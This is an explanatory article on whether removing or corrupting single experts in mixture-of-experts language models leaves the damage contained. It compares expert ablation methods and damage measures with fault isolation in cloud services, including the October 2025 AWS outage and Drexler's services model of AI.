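# Removing or damaging single experts in mixture-of-experts models as a test of fault containment

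## What is an expert in a mixture-of-experts model, and what is a contained fault?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of input. This design lets a model grow without a matching increase in computation, and it has become the usual way to build very large language models. Because each expert has its own weights, a researcher can delete or damage one without changing the rest of the model. Engineers call a fault in any system contained if it harms only the work that needs the faulty part. Testing the model after an expert is deleted or damaged helps show whether the harm is contained in this way or affects everything the model does.

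### How the layer works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, usually a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another, so that the vector for a pronoun can take in something about the noun before it. The feed-forward part, a small neural network, then transforms each token's vector without reference to the others. Both parts add to the vector and never replace it, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee set out in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026):

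vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + feed-forward update

This running total is called the residual stream. Every later layer reads from it, and a component can affect the model's prediction only by adding to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

In an ordinary ("dense") model each layer has one feed-forward network, and every token goes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks side by side, plus a router that chooses among them. For one token with vector x, the layer does the following:

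1. The router multiplies x by a small learned matrix, which gives one score for each expert.
2. The layer picks the k experts with the highest scores and runs only those.
3. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by a gate weight, a number computed from the router's scores.
4. It adds up the results and puts the sum into the residual stream.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, write the output y of the layer as

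y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), with the sum running over the top k experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its gate weight. The gate weights come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In the formula of Engmann and colleagues the softmax covers all the experts in the layer. In the version that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes, it covers only the chosen ones, so the weights in the sum always total one. Either way the gate weight also sets how far a bad output can reach: the same wrong vector moves the sum ten times as far at a weight of 0.5 as at 0.05.

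Some models add a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's output. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasoning for the version that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses. Tokens that go to different experts often need some of the same common knowledge, so several experts end up learning it separately. A shared expert can hold that knowledge once, leaving the others free to learn different things. In the paper's formula, the shared expert's output is added to the sum without being scaled by a gate weight. *DeepSeekMoE* also splits experts into smaller ones and has each token use more of them. For example, going from 2 experts out of 16 to 8 out of 64 raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to more than 4.4 billion.

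Many experiments use the same few open models. The figures here come from Engmann and colleagues and from *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, except those for Mixtral, a model made by the French company Mistral, which come from Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*.

| Model | Layers with experts | Experts the router can choose, per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts per layer |
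|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, therefore has 6,144 experts, and each token passes through 384 of them. OLMoE, a fully open research model, has 1,024, of which each token uses 128. Newer models are larger. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 384 experts per layer for Kimi-K2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network) for Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active.

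One expert is a very small part of a mixture-of-experts model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports parameter counts for a model with 31.75 billion parameters. An expert that the router can choose has just under 10 million, about 1/3,200 of the total, while all the experts together make up 94 percent.

### Why the word "expert" suggests specialists

In a model with 128 experts per layer, the experts are not divided by subject, with one for medicine, one for law and one for French, though the name may suggest it. If they were, the effect of losing one would be easy to predict. The model would get worse at medicine, for example, but stay as good at law.

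The word "expert" comes from an older design, which Dai and colleagues trace to work by Jacobs and others in 1991. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) explains that each expert in a classical mixture was a local model for its own region of the possible inputs. In a typical large language model, nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Their division of labour emerges as training adjusts the router and the experts together. Training also usually includes a penalty for uneven use, called load balancing, because otherwise the router tends to send most inputs to a few experts and the rest learn very little.

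Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether each expert specializes in one subject. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into thousands of narrow features that can each be roughly captured by a short description. For every expert in a layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it and sorted the descriptions into about 50 topics. If an expert specialized in one subject, its features would all fall under one topic. The average expert's features covered 11.3 topics in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, where random assignment would give about 16.6. Experts therefore show some specialization, but the average number of topics is closer to what chance would give than to one.

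Lasy and colleagues offer load balancing as one explanation. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to split each subject among several experts to spread the tokens evenly. But this explanation depends on small batches, and OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens don't look small.

Herbst and colleagues find experts that specialize in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in whole fields like biology. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report a "standing committee", a small group of experts that receives most of the routing weight in every subject from mathematics to law. Their test used exam questions and, by default, recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice prompt, that token may well be the same formatting whatever the subject, so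 some of the overlap could come from the format. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found neurons exclusive to one domain within experts used for several domains. Experts with more than their share of a domain's exclusive neurons also tended to receive more of that domain's tokens, with median correlations between 0.37 and 0.67.

These accounts lead to different guesses about what happens when an expert is damaged or removed. Losing an expert that only closes brackets should impair that one small skill. Losing one that covers eleven unrelated topics should slightly impair all eleven, and losing one that works as part of a committee should impair the model on every task. Records of the router's choices can't show which account is right because, as Herbst and colleagues point out, a chosen expert may still output a vector close to zero. Finding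 out requires damaging the expert and measuring the effect.

### What the experts have in common

Mixtral's full name, Mixtral 8x7B, reads like eight models of 7 billion parameters each, which would make 56 billion. The real total is 47 billion, because the experts share the attention layers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Attention is only one of the things that all the experts in a model have in common:

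- the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors at the start, and the output projection, which turns vectors into next-token scores at the end
- the attention layers
- the normalization steps, which rescale the vector before each part of a layer reads it
- the routers, one for all the experts in a layer
- the residual stream

Faults spread mainly through the residual stream, and nothing along the way isolates them. Suppose an expert in layer 10 produces a wrong vector for one token. The layer scales that vector by its gate weight and adds it to the stream along with the outputs of the other chosen experts. The resulting sum doesn't record where each part came from. Attention in layer 11 then uses the altered sum, both for that token and for any later token that attends to it. The router in layer 11 also scores the altered vector, and may pick different experts as a result.

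### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the field that studies how far people can rely on a system, distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, hidden or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

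The definitions carry over fairly well to a mixture-of-experts model. Bad numbers in an expert's weights are a fault, a wrong vector in the residual stream is an error, and a wrong answer to the user is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues add that many errors never cause a failure, and that a fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. The fault in a damaged expert is dormant for every token that the router sends only to other experts.

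A damaged expert is dormant for most tokens, but unless the router's choices follow the subject closely, it will still process some tokens in almost any long text. If a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer used its experts evenly, each would process one token in sixteen, or about 60 tokens of a 1,000-token article. Attention can also carry the damaged expert's errors to tokens that expert never processed.

Containment concerns how far a fault's effects spread. *Error Containment* (2006), a Bell Labs paper, describes the aim as limiting the parts of a system that an error infects. Cloud providers promise something similar for separate services. AWS's *REL 10. How do you use fault isolation to protect your workload?* describes a boundary outside which components are unaffected. For aircraft computers, Torres-Pomales (2015), in *Overview of Risk Mitigation for Safety-Critical Computer-Based Systems*, a NASA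 report, defines a fault containment region as "a discrete unit of failure". Engineers have to build such a region, put isolation mechanisms around it, and look for shared causes that could make several regions fail at once. An ordinary expert has not been engineered this way, so if its faults stay contained, that is a by-product of training.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a fault in one expert is contained if it harms only the work that depends on that expert. A fair test requires specifying beforehand which tasks should suffer, for instance from the subjects whose tokens the router sends to that expert, and then measuring the other tasks as well. Otherwise, "depends on" could just mean "gets worse when the expert fails", and every result would count as containment, even a collapse on all tasks. Containment can also be partial, since Avižienis and colleagues treat dependence as a matter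 of degree, from total dependence to complete independence.

### Three ways to lose an expert

Ablating an expert means switching it off to see what depended on it. Papers often call this dropping the expert. The experimenter can either replace the expert's output with zero (zeroing) or prevent the router from selecting it, so that the router selects the next-best expert instead (masking).

Pruning permanently removes experts, usually to save memory. As *Tying the Loop* notes, each token uses only a few experts, but all of them have to be loaded. Engmann and colleagues describe the standard procedure as ranking the experts by some statistic, removing the lowest-ranked ones, and then training the model a little more to recover what it lost. This extra training makes a pruned model poor evidence about faults, because it may have repaired the damage before anyone measured it. The term "pruning"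 is also used loosely. Su and colleagues, for example, apply it to ablation experiments.

Corruption leaves the expert in use but makes its weights or outputs wrong. Torres-Pomales makes a similar distinction for aircraft systems, between a passive failure, in which a function stops, and an active failure, in which it keeps running but does the wrong thing. Safety engineers generally prefer passive failures, because a stopped part sends no false output to the rest of the system. Corrupting an expert may likewise do more harm than zeroing it. Zeroing removes one term from the sum, so the change can be no larger than the expert's contribution, whereas a corrupted expert can add a vector of any size and direction. A model that tolerates ablation may therefore still fail when an expert is corrupted.

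If one expert fails, do only some tasks suffer, or all of them? Removing an expert may also cause no measurable harm. That would be evidence of redundancy, meaning that other experts can make up for the lost one, but it would not test containment, because there would be no harm to contain.

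## What happens to the other services when one separate service fails?

Suppose a company runs two AI services, one that translates text and one that writes code. If the translation service crashes, the coding service keeps working as accurately as before. Most of the reasons for this don't apply to an expert in a mixture-of-experts model.

Each service runs as its own process, with its own weights and with memory that other programs can't change. Other programs use the translation service only through an interface that accepts text and returns either a translation or an error. When the translation process dies, the coding service still produces the same code, because it receives the same requests, applies the same weights to them, and uses nothing from the translation service in its calculations.

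The crash does harm the programs that send requests to the translation service (its callers, or clients). A travel site that uses the service to translate hotel reviews into English gets an error, or stops waiting after several seconds without a reply. In either case, the site can, for example, show the review in its original language. Engineers can then restart the translation service, or give it new weights, without changing or restarting the coding service.

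### Four criteria for a contained failure

The example suggests four criteria:

1. Work unrelated to the failed part continues.
2. Callers can tell that the part has failed.
3. The harm reaches only known dependants, meaning programs that engineers already knew to rely on the part.
4. Engineers can repair the part without changing the others.

For the coding service, "continues" means its output stays identical. A mixture-of-experts model can't meet that standard on text with tokens that the removed expert would have processed, because removing the expert changes the residual stream. A fairer test for experts is whether scores on unrelated tasks fall by more than chance variation.

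Experts do worst on visibility. A crashed service returns an error or nothing, and the caller can react to either. A mixture-of-experts layer adds its experts' outputs into one sum, which has no place for an error message. If one expert's output becomes zero, the later layers process a slightly different vector and the model still answers. An ordinary expert therefore fails this criterion by design, whatever an ablation experiment finds, unless engineers add a separate check on its output. Separate services can also fail invisibly, for example when a translation service returns fluent but wrong translations.

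A company can list the programs that depend on its translation service by looking up which ones call it. No such list exists for an expert, so a researcher has to predict what depends on it before removing or damaging it. Putting back a saved copy of the expert's weights restores the model exactly. Swapping in a newly trained expert is harder, because the router and the other experts were trained with the old one.

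### Timeouts, circuit breakers and bulkheads

A service that crashes is easier for other services to handle than one that stops responding. Fowler (2014) points out in *Circuit Breaker* that a call to a program on another machine can hang without a response. If many callers hang at once, they can use up resources that other work needs. Engineers commonly use three defences against this.

A timeout, or deadline, limits how long a caller waits for a reply. If none arrives in time, the caller gets an error, which makes the failure visible. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, describes the trade-off in choosing the limit. A long deadline lets a stuck request tie up resources, while a short one makes slow but legitimate requests fail every time.

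A circuit breaker is software that sits between a caller and a service and counts failures. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker "opens" after a set number of failures within a set period, and further calls then fail at once instead of waiting. Later the breaker becomes half-open and lets some calls through as a trial. A set number of successes in a row closes it again, and a single failure reopens it. This protects the caller and gives the failing service a chance to recover.

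The bulkhead pattern in software is named after the partitions in a ship's hull, which stop water in one damaged section from flooding the rest. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* gives the example of a program that calls several services using one shared pool of network connections. If one service stops responding, requests to it hold connections open until the pool is empty, and the program can no longer reach the services that still work. With a separate pool for each service, the program runs out of connections only to the service that failed.

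A typical mixture-of-experts layer has none of these defences. The router chooses experts before any of them runs, so a bad output doesn't lower the score of the expert that produced it. Unlike a circuit breaker, the router keeps sending a damaged expert much the same tokens as before.

### How failures spread between separate services

Engineers need these defences because a failure in one separate service can still cause others to fail. Google defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback, in which the failure of one part of a system makes the other parts more likely to fail.

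Waiting alone can do a lot of damage. In a worked example from Google, ten servers have 100 threads each, and a thread handles one request at a time. The servers receive 1,000 requests per second, and each request takes a tenth of a second, so about 100 of the 1,000 threads are busy. Then part of a database becomes unavailable, and 5 percent of requests never finish. If the deadline is 100 seconds, the number of threads needed is:

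- stuck requests: 50 per second × 100 seconds = 5,000 threads
- all other requests: 950 per second × 0.1 seconds = 95 threads

The servers need 5,095 threads but have only 1,000, so they can handle 19.6 percent of requests. The other 80.4 percent fail, though only 5 percent needed the missing data. With a one-second deadline, the requests for that data would need 50 threads instead of 5,000, and every other request would succeed.

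Overload is the most common cause of cascading failures, according to Google. Suppose one group of servers handles 1,000 requests per second, and a second group fails. The software that distributes requests sends the second group's share to the first, which now receives 1,200. If that is more than the first group can handle, redirecting the requests spreads the failure. The first group's servers start to crash or miss deadlines, and it completes well under the 1,000 requests per second it managed before.

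Retries make overload worse. If a service can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100, it rejects 100. The callers send those 100 again a second later, on top of the usual 10,100, so the service rejects 200, then 300, and so on. Engineers call this a retry storm. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one user click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on a database that is already overloaded.

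Reducing the load to its old level may not end such a cascade. In another of Google's examples, a service that worked at 10,000 requests per second starts crashing at 11,000. Going back to 9,000 almost certainly won't help, because most of the servers are down at any moment and the few that have restarted immediately face the whole load. If only a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the service can recover.

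Services can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point in its subtitle, "You're only as available as the sum of your dependencies". If two services are each down 0.1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down at once for about 30 seconds a year. If they also share a database that is down 0.1 percent of the time, that rises to nearly nine hours.

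A failure at Google Cloud on June 12, 2025 shows how easy it is to overlook a shared dependency. According to the company's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), Google had introduced new code one region at a time, a standard way to keep a bad change from reaching every region at once. But the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, so the gradual introduction never tested it. When such a policy change arrived with some fields left blank by mistake, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. The program that checks usage limits then crashed repeatedly in every region, because each region's separate copy of the program read the same data.

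Like services, experts have shared dependencies, most importantly the residual stream. Overload and retries have no direct counterpart in a model's arithmetic, because an expert's output for a token doesn't depend on how many other tokens the expert processes, and a layer runs each chosen expert only once. Overload and retries can still affect the machines that hold the experts.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

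On October 19 and 20, 2025, a fault in one database service disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, for more than 14 hours. InfoQ (2025) reports that the fault affected most AWS services in Northern Virginia, the company's most popular region. Outside AWS, it disrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence in detail. All times below are Pacific.

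The database service, DynamoDB, relies on DNS, the internet's directory, to turn its name into the network addresses of its machines. One program at AWS regularly draws up a new plan for DynamoDB's directory entries, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate data centre zones so that the work can continue if one fails. That night one copy was unusually slow. While it worked through an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and started deleting plans that were long out of date. The slow copy had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but that was no longer true, and it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan, which was now active. This left DynamoDB's entry for the region empty, and the automatic system couldn't repair it. The fault required more than one copy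 to be running, so the redundancy itself made it possible.

From 11:48 PM, no program could open a new connection to DynamoDB through its usual address in the region. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 AM and had restored the directory by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40.

By then the failure had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management system keeps a temporary lease on each physical machine and checks the machine every few minutes. Those checks need DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out during the outage. EC2 can't start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. The timeouts, which normally protect the system, added to the work and helped keep it stuck.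 AWS calls this state "congestive collapse".

Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming requests and restarting parts of the management system, which had leases on every machine by 5:28. But a backlog of network settings had built up, so some new virtual servers started without a working connection. This made automatic health checks fail in the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. The load balancers took working equipment out of service, then restored it when the next check succeeded. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 AM, which ended the connection errors. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 PM, and the last of the main disruptions ended at 2:20 PM, almost twelve hours after the repair to the directory.

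Virtual servers that were running before the outage stayed healthy throughout. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged.

For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, also couldn't run queries in any region using their ordinary AWS user credentials, because a defect made Redshift everywhere rely on an identity service in Northern Virginia. Customers who logged in with accounts local to their own cluster did not have this problem.

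The AWS support centre shows why a visible failure is safer than a wrong answer. When the outage began, the centre switched to another region, as designed. It was also designed to bypass the subsystem that supplies account information if that subsystem failed to respond properly. Instead, the subsystem returned invalid answers, and the centre acted on them, blocking legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours. A corrupted expert poses the same problem because it still returns output, which the rest of the model uses.

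Engineers fixed DynamoDB's directory without changing any other service, but the services that had relied on DynamoDB stayed broken because the outage had left them with expired leases and long queues. A fault in a mixture-of-experts model has fewer lasting effects, because the model's weights don't change while it answers. Once engineers restore a damaged expert, the model processes new text as it did before the fault. Only a text already in progress is still affected, through the words the model has written and the vectors it has stored for them.

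### Drexler's picture of AI as many services

The comparison between AI and separate services comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed that general AI could consist of many services, including services that develop new services. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He argued against the common assumption that very advanced AI must be a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself.

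Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translation is one of his main examples. A translation system might need enormous knowledge of the world, but it only has to turn one text into another and needs no plans beyond that. He describes typical services as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and expects services as different as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to run on "substantially distinct computational systems".

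Drexler connects reliability with building systems from separate services, because engineers can test components one by one and reuse those that have proved dependable. He lists redundant components among the safety features this structure makes possible, and argues that distinct parts make a system easier to understand and predict. These claims are about how people can design and check a system. They don't predict that the other services will keep running when one fails, and the services model alone wouldn't justify that prediction. In Drexler's model, each service may also be a client of narrower services, so a failure can spread by many routes. Apart from outages, he warns that linked services could start to behave like an agent that nobody intended.

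Drexler's report also cites a mixture-of-experts translation model from 2017, whose thousands of experts came to specialize in different aspects of language without anyone assigning those roles. He takes this as evidence that dividing up labour is useful enough to emerge even inside a system trained on what looks like a single task. He also suggests that choosing an expert can be understood as calling on a very small "service" inside the network.

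But specialization is only part of what makes a service separate. The experts in that translation model learned together as parts of one network, and a caller could use them only through the whole model. Drexler observes that when engineers train a system as a whole, what its components learn doesn't match the distinct tasks a user would see. If that is true of experts, losing one could affect seemingly unrelated tasks, even though each expert is a separate option for the router.

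## How is an expert removed, and how is the damage measured?

Removing an expert requires choosing what the layer will use in place of its output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that the neural networks behind large language models have no null value for a component's output. Two researchers who remove the same expert from the same model can therefore get different results if they choose different replacements.

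### Zeroing and masking the same expert

Take a layer with four experts, of which each token uses two. For one token, the router gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, so it picks experts 1 and 2. Suppose the softmax covers only the chosen experts, as in the formula that *AIMER* (2026), a paper on pruning, gives. The gate weights are then:

- expert 1: e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 7.389 / 10.107 = 0.731
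- expert 2: e^1.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 2.718 / 10.107 = 0.269

If E1 stands for the output of expert 1, and so on, the layer adds 0.731 E1 + 0.269 E2 to the residual stream.

Zeroing expert 1 removes its output after the router has set the gate weights, so the layer adds only 0.269 E2. Masking expert 1 removes it before the router picks its top two, so the router picks experts 2 and 3, and the layer adds 0.622 E2 + 0.378 E3.

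Masking brings in a substitute expert and more than doubles the weight of expert 2, which was working normally. If experts 1, 2 and 3 all produced the same vector, masking would change nothing, while zeroing would shrink the layer's output by 73 percent. A model can therefore look redundant under masking and fragile under zeroing.

The damage from masking an expert depends on which expert replaces it. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) kept a model at 8 experts per token but changed how it used them. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error, explained below) rose by 1,667 percent on a standard set of Wikipedia articles when the experts were chosen at random. It rose by only 49.7 percent with the right experts but without the router's gate weights. The next-best expert should be an imperfect substitute, but a much better one than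 a random expert.

Zeroing has a different weakness. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a zero is typically unlike anything the network processed in training. This is only partly true of experts, because an expert adds exactly zero for every token that the router sends elsewhere. However, the model in the example was never trained with gate weights that total 0.269 instead of one.

Researchers who study other parts of a model often replace a part's output with its average output (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers a constant chosen to do as little harm as possible. The choice of replacement can greatly affect the result. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components thought to produce a given prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros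 and in 3 percent with resampled outputs. Replacing one expert is a far smaller change, so the gap between methods is probably smaller too.

### Which fault each method imitates

| Method | Layer output in the example | Fault it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.731 E1 + 0.269 E2 | None |
| Zeroing | 0.269 E2 | An output goes missing and the router doesn't react |
| Masking | 0.622 E2 + 0.378 E3 | The system has detected the loss and routes around it |
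| Corruption | 0.731 × a wrong vector + 0.269 E2 | The expert's weights are wrong and no check catches it |
| Pruning and retraining | Depends on the retraining | Engineers remove the expert for good and repair the model |

Masking an expert requires first finding the fault. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Huawei use masking this way, as a recovery step after a processor fails.

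In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) corrupted an expert by overwriting its weights with random numbers. They wanted to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, and argued that zeroing the weights is unrealistic because injured brain tissue often stays active. They drew the numbers from a range that keeps signals at a normal size, so the corruption is fairly mild, and a fault that produced enormous outputs could do more harm. In a follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used both zeroing and random weights.

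*Bridging Brains and Models* also tested recovery by freezing the damaged experts and training the intact ones on everyday dialogue. The model regained a significant part of its language ability. As with pruning, a score taken after such training reflects both the damage and the repair.

Experiments also differ in how widely they remove the expert. The 2026 audit by Engmann and colleagues zeroed an expert for one token in one layer, which resembles a momentary glitch. It measured only the prediction at that token, so it did not count any harm that attention carried to later tokens. Removing an expert from one layer for every token is closer to a permanent fault.

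*ReviveMoE* treats a failed expert as missing from every mixture-of-experts layer at once. Experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks, so losing "one" expert in this sense would mean losing 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Dai and colleagues moved further from a real fault by masking a share of the highest-scoring experts for each token. The missing experts therefore changed from token to token, so this method tests redundancy rather than the loss of a particular expert.

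The damage also depends on which layers the masked experts are in. Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026), in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, masked 40 percent of the experts in ten layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had the model translate 100 pieces of code. When they masked experts in the last ten layers, 80 translations were identical or close to the intact model's, compared with 64 when they masked experts in the first ten.

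### Four measures of damage

Loss measures, in nats, how badly the model predicts the next token. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If removing an expert lowers that probability from 0.50 to 0.40, the loss rises by 0.223 nats, from 0.693 to 0.916.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A 0.1 nat rise in loss always multiplies perplexity by 1.105, so the 49.7 percent rise in perplexity above corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.40 nats, and the 1,667 percent rise to about 2.87 nats.

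Loss is sensitive to small changes, but averaging it can hide rare, severe ones. If 95 of 100 tokens are unaffected and the other five get worse by 2 nats each, the average rises by 0.1 nats, the same as if every token got worse by 0.1 nats. For one of their experiments, Engmann and colleagues report the median and 95th percentile alongside the mean, which distinguishes these two cases. An average over general text also can't show which tasks suffer.

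Task accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, is closer to what a user would notice. But it misses damage that makes the model less sure of a right answer without changing it, and new right answers can cancel out lost ones. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, masked small random sets of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and asked it factual questions in 31 languages. Their percentages work out to about 29 right answers lost and 39 wrong answers corrected, so accuracy rose slightly. It therefore helps to count losses and gains separately, as they did.

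Similar scores can also come from different kinds of damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights in small dense models and checked the models' output for 21 symptoms of aphasia. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 percent of responses after damage to attention and in 59.4 percent after damage to feed-forward networks. Feed-forward damage more often led to vague or off-topic text, while attention damage impaired fluency more.

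Displacement is the distance the removal moves the residual stream, measured as the length of the difference between the layer's output with the expert and without it. In the worked example, the difference is 0.731 E1 under zeroing and 0.731 E1 − 0.353 E2 − 0.378 E3 under masking. In dependability engineering terms, displacement measures the error, which may never become a failure because later layers may be unaffected by the change or compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of compensation, called self-repair, in language models. Even a small displacement can do a lot of harm if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

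### The damage table

A researcher needs to compare accuracy on several tasks after each removal to find out whether the harm is contained. A damage table has one row per removed expert and one column per task. The invented numbers below show how many percentage points of accuracy each task loses. Differences of 1 point are within chance variation.

| Removed expert | Task predicted to suffer | Arithmetic | French | Law |
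|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Arithmetic | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| C | French | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| D | Law | 14 | 11 | 13 |

Removing expert A causes no measurable harm. Other experts may be compensating for its loss, or these tasks may not depend on it. Removing B or C harms only the predicted task, so the damage is contained, at least across the three tasks tested. Removing D lowers performance on all three tasks.

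If the researcher had tested only the predicted task in each case, expert B would show a loss of 12 points in arithmetic and expert D a loss of 13 in law, and both would look like specialists. Those two losses alone wouldn't show whether either fault was contained or general. In one of their tests, Li, Wang and colleagues masked the experts that each task used most and then reran only that task. Such a test can show how much a task needs its most-used experts, but not whether masking them also damages other tasks.

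Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that comparing the removal of a task's components only with random removals can mislead. They identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that each of six tasks relied on in dense models. For most tasks, removing these components did more harm than removing random ones, which researchers often take as proof that they have found the right parts. Li and Subramani then measured the harm to each task from removing the other tasks' components. On average, a task lost only 0.7 points more accuracy from losing its own components than from losing another task's. The gap was 5.4 points with a different method of finding the components, and 27 to 29 points for sets of individual neurons, so removing neurons can do task-specific harm even when removing whole heads and blocks does general harm.

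*Bridging Brains and Models* reports the damage to OLMoE in a table with 1,024 rows and two columns, one for sentence meaning and one for grammar. The researchers corrupted one expert at a time, ran both tests, and restored the expert before corrupting the next. They linked aphasia-like grammar problems to damage spread across many experts, and problems with meaning to more localized damage. Both tests measure language skills, so the table can't show whether corrupting an expert would affect an unrelated task such as arithmetic.

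### Controls

Removing any expert might do some harm, so researchers usually compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random experts from the same layers. For each question, Bandarkar and colleagues identified about 20 of the 5,760 experts that the router can choose in GLM-4.5-Air. With those experts masked, the model lost 48.0 percent of the answers it had previously got right. The loss was 5.0 percent for random sets of the same size and 7.3 percent for experts identified for a different question. The last figure suggests that the method mostly found experts needed for particular facts, not for answering questions in general.

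A random control expert may process hardly any of a question's tokens, in which case masking it does little. A stricter control would mask experts that the method did not select but that process as many of the question's tokens as the selected ones.

One random draw can also mislead, because it may include an unusually important expert. Several draws give a range of results. The intact model needs repeat runs as well, because Bandarkar and colleagues found that about 2 percent of results changed from one run to the next with no expert removed.

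Small tests add more uncertainty. For a model that scores 80 percent on 100 questions, the standard error is 4 points, so a 3-point drop may be due to chance. Asking the same questions before and after the removal reduces this uncertainty. Testing many experts on many tasks also produces false alarms. A table of 1,024 experts and ten tasks has 10,240 cells, and a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would flag about 512 of them even if no expert mattered. Engmann and colleagues set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests they ran.

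A task can't reveal damage if the intact model already scores near chance. Guessing on four-option questions scores 25 percent, so a model that scores 26 percent will seem unharmed whatever the researcher removes. Li and Subramani had this problem when they tested versions of a model saved early in training. Its accuracy was around chance for most of that period, which made the effect of removing components hard to interpret.

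Tasks also differ in how easily they break. Suppose damage lowers the reliability of every reasoning step from 99 to 97 percent. Accuracy on a one-step task falls by 2 points, while accuracy on a maths problem that needs 20 correct steps in a row falls from 82 to 54 percent. In a table of results by task, this would look like the loss of a maths expert, even though the damage affects every reasoning step equally.

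### Single and double dissociation

Researchers who study brain injury have the same problem. A patient who can no longer do task X but can still do task Y shows a single dissociation. The injured area may serve X in particular, or X may be harder, so any injury would affect it first.

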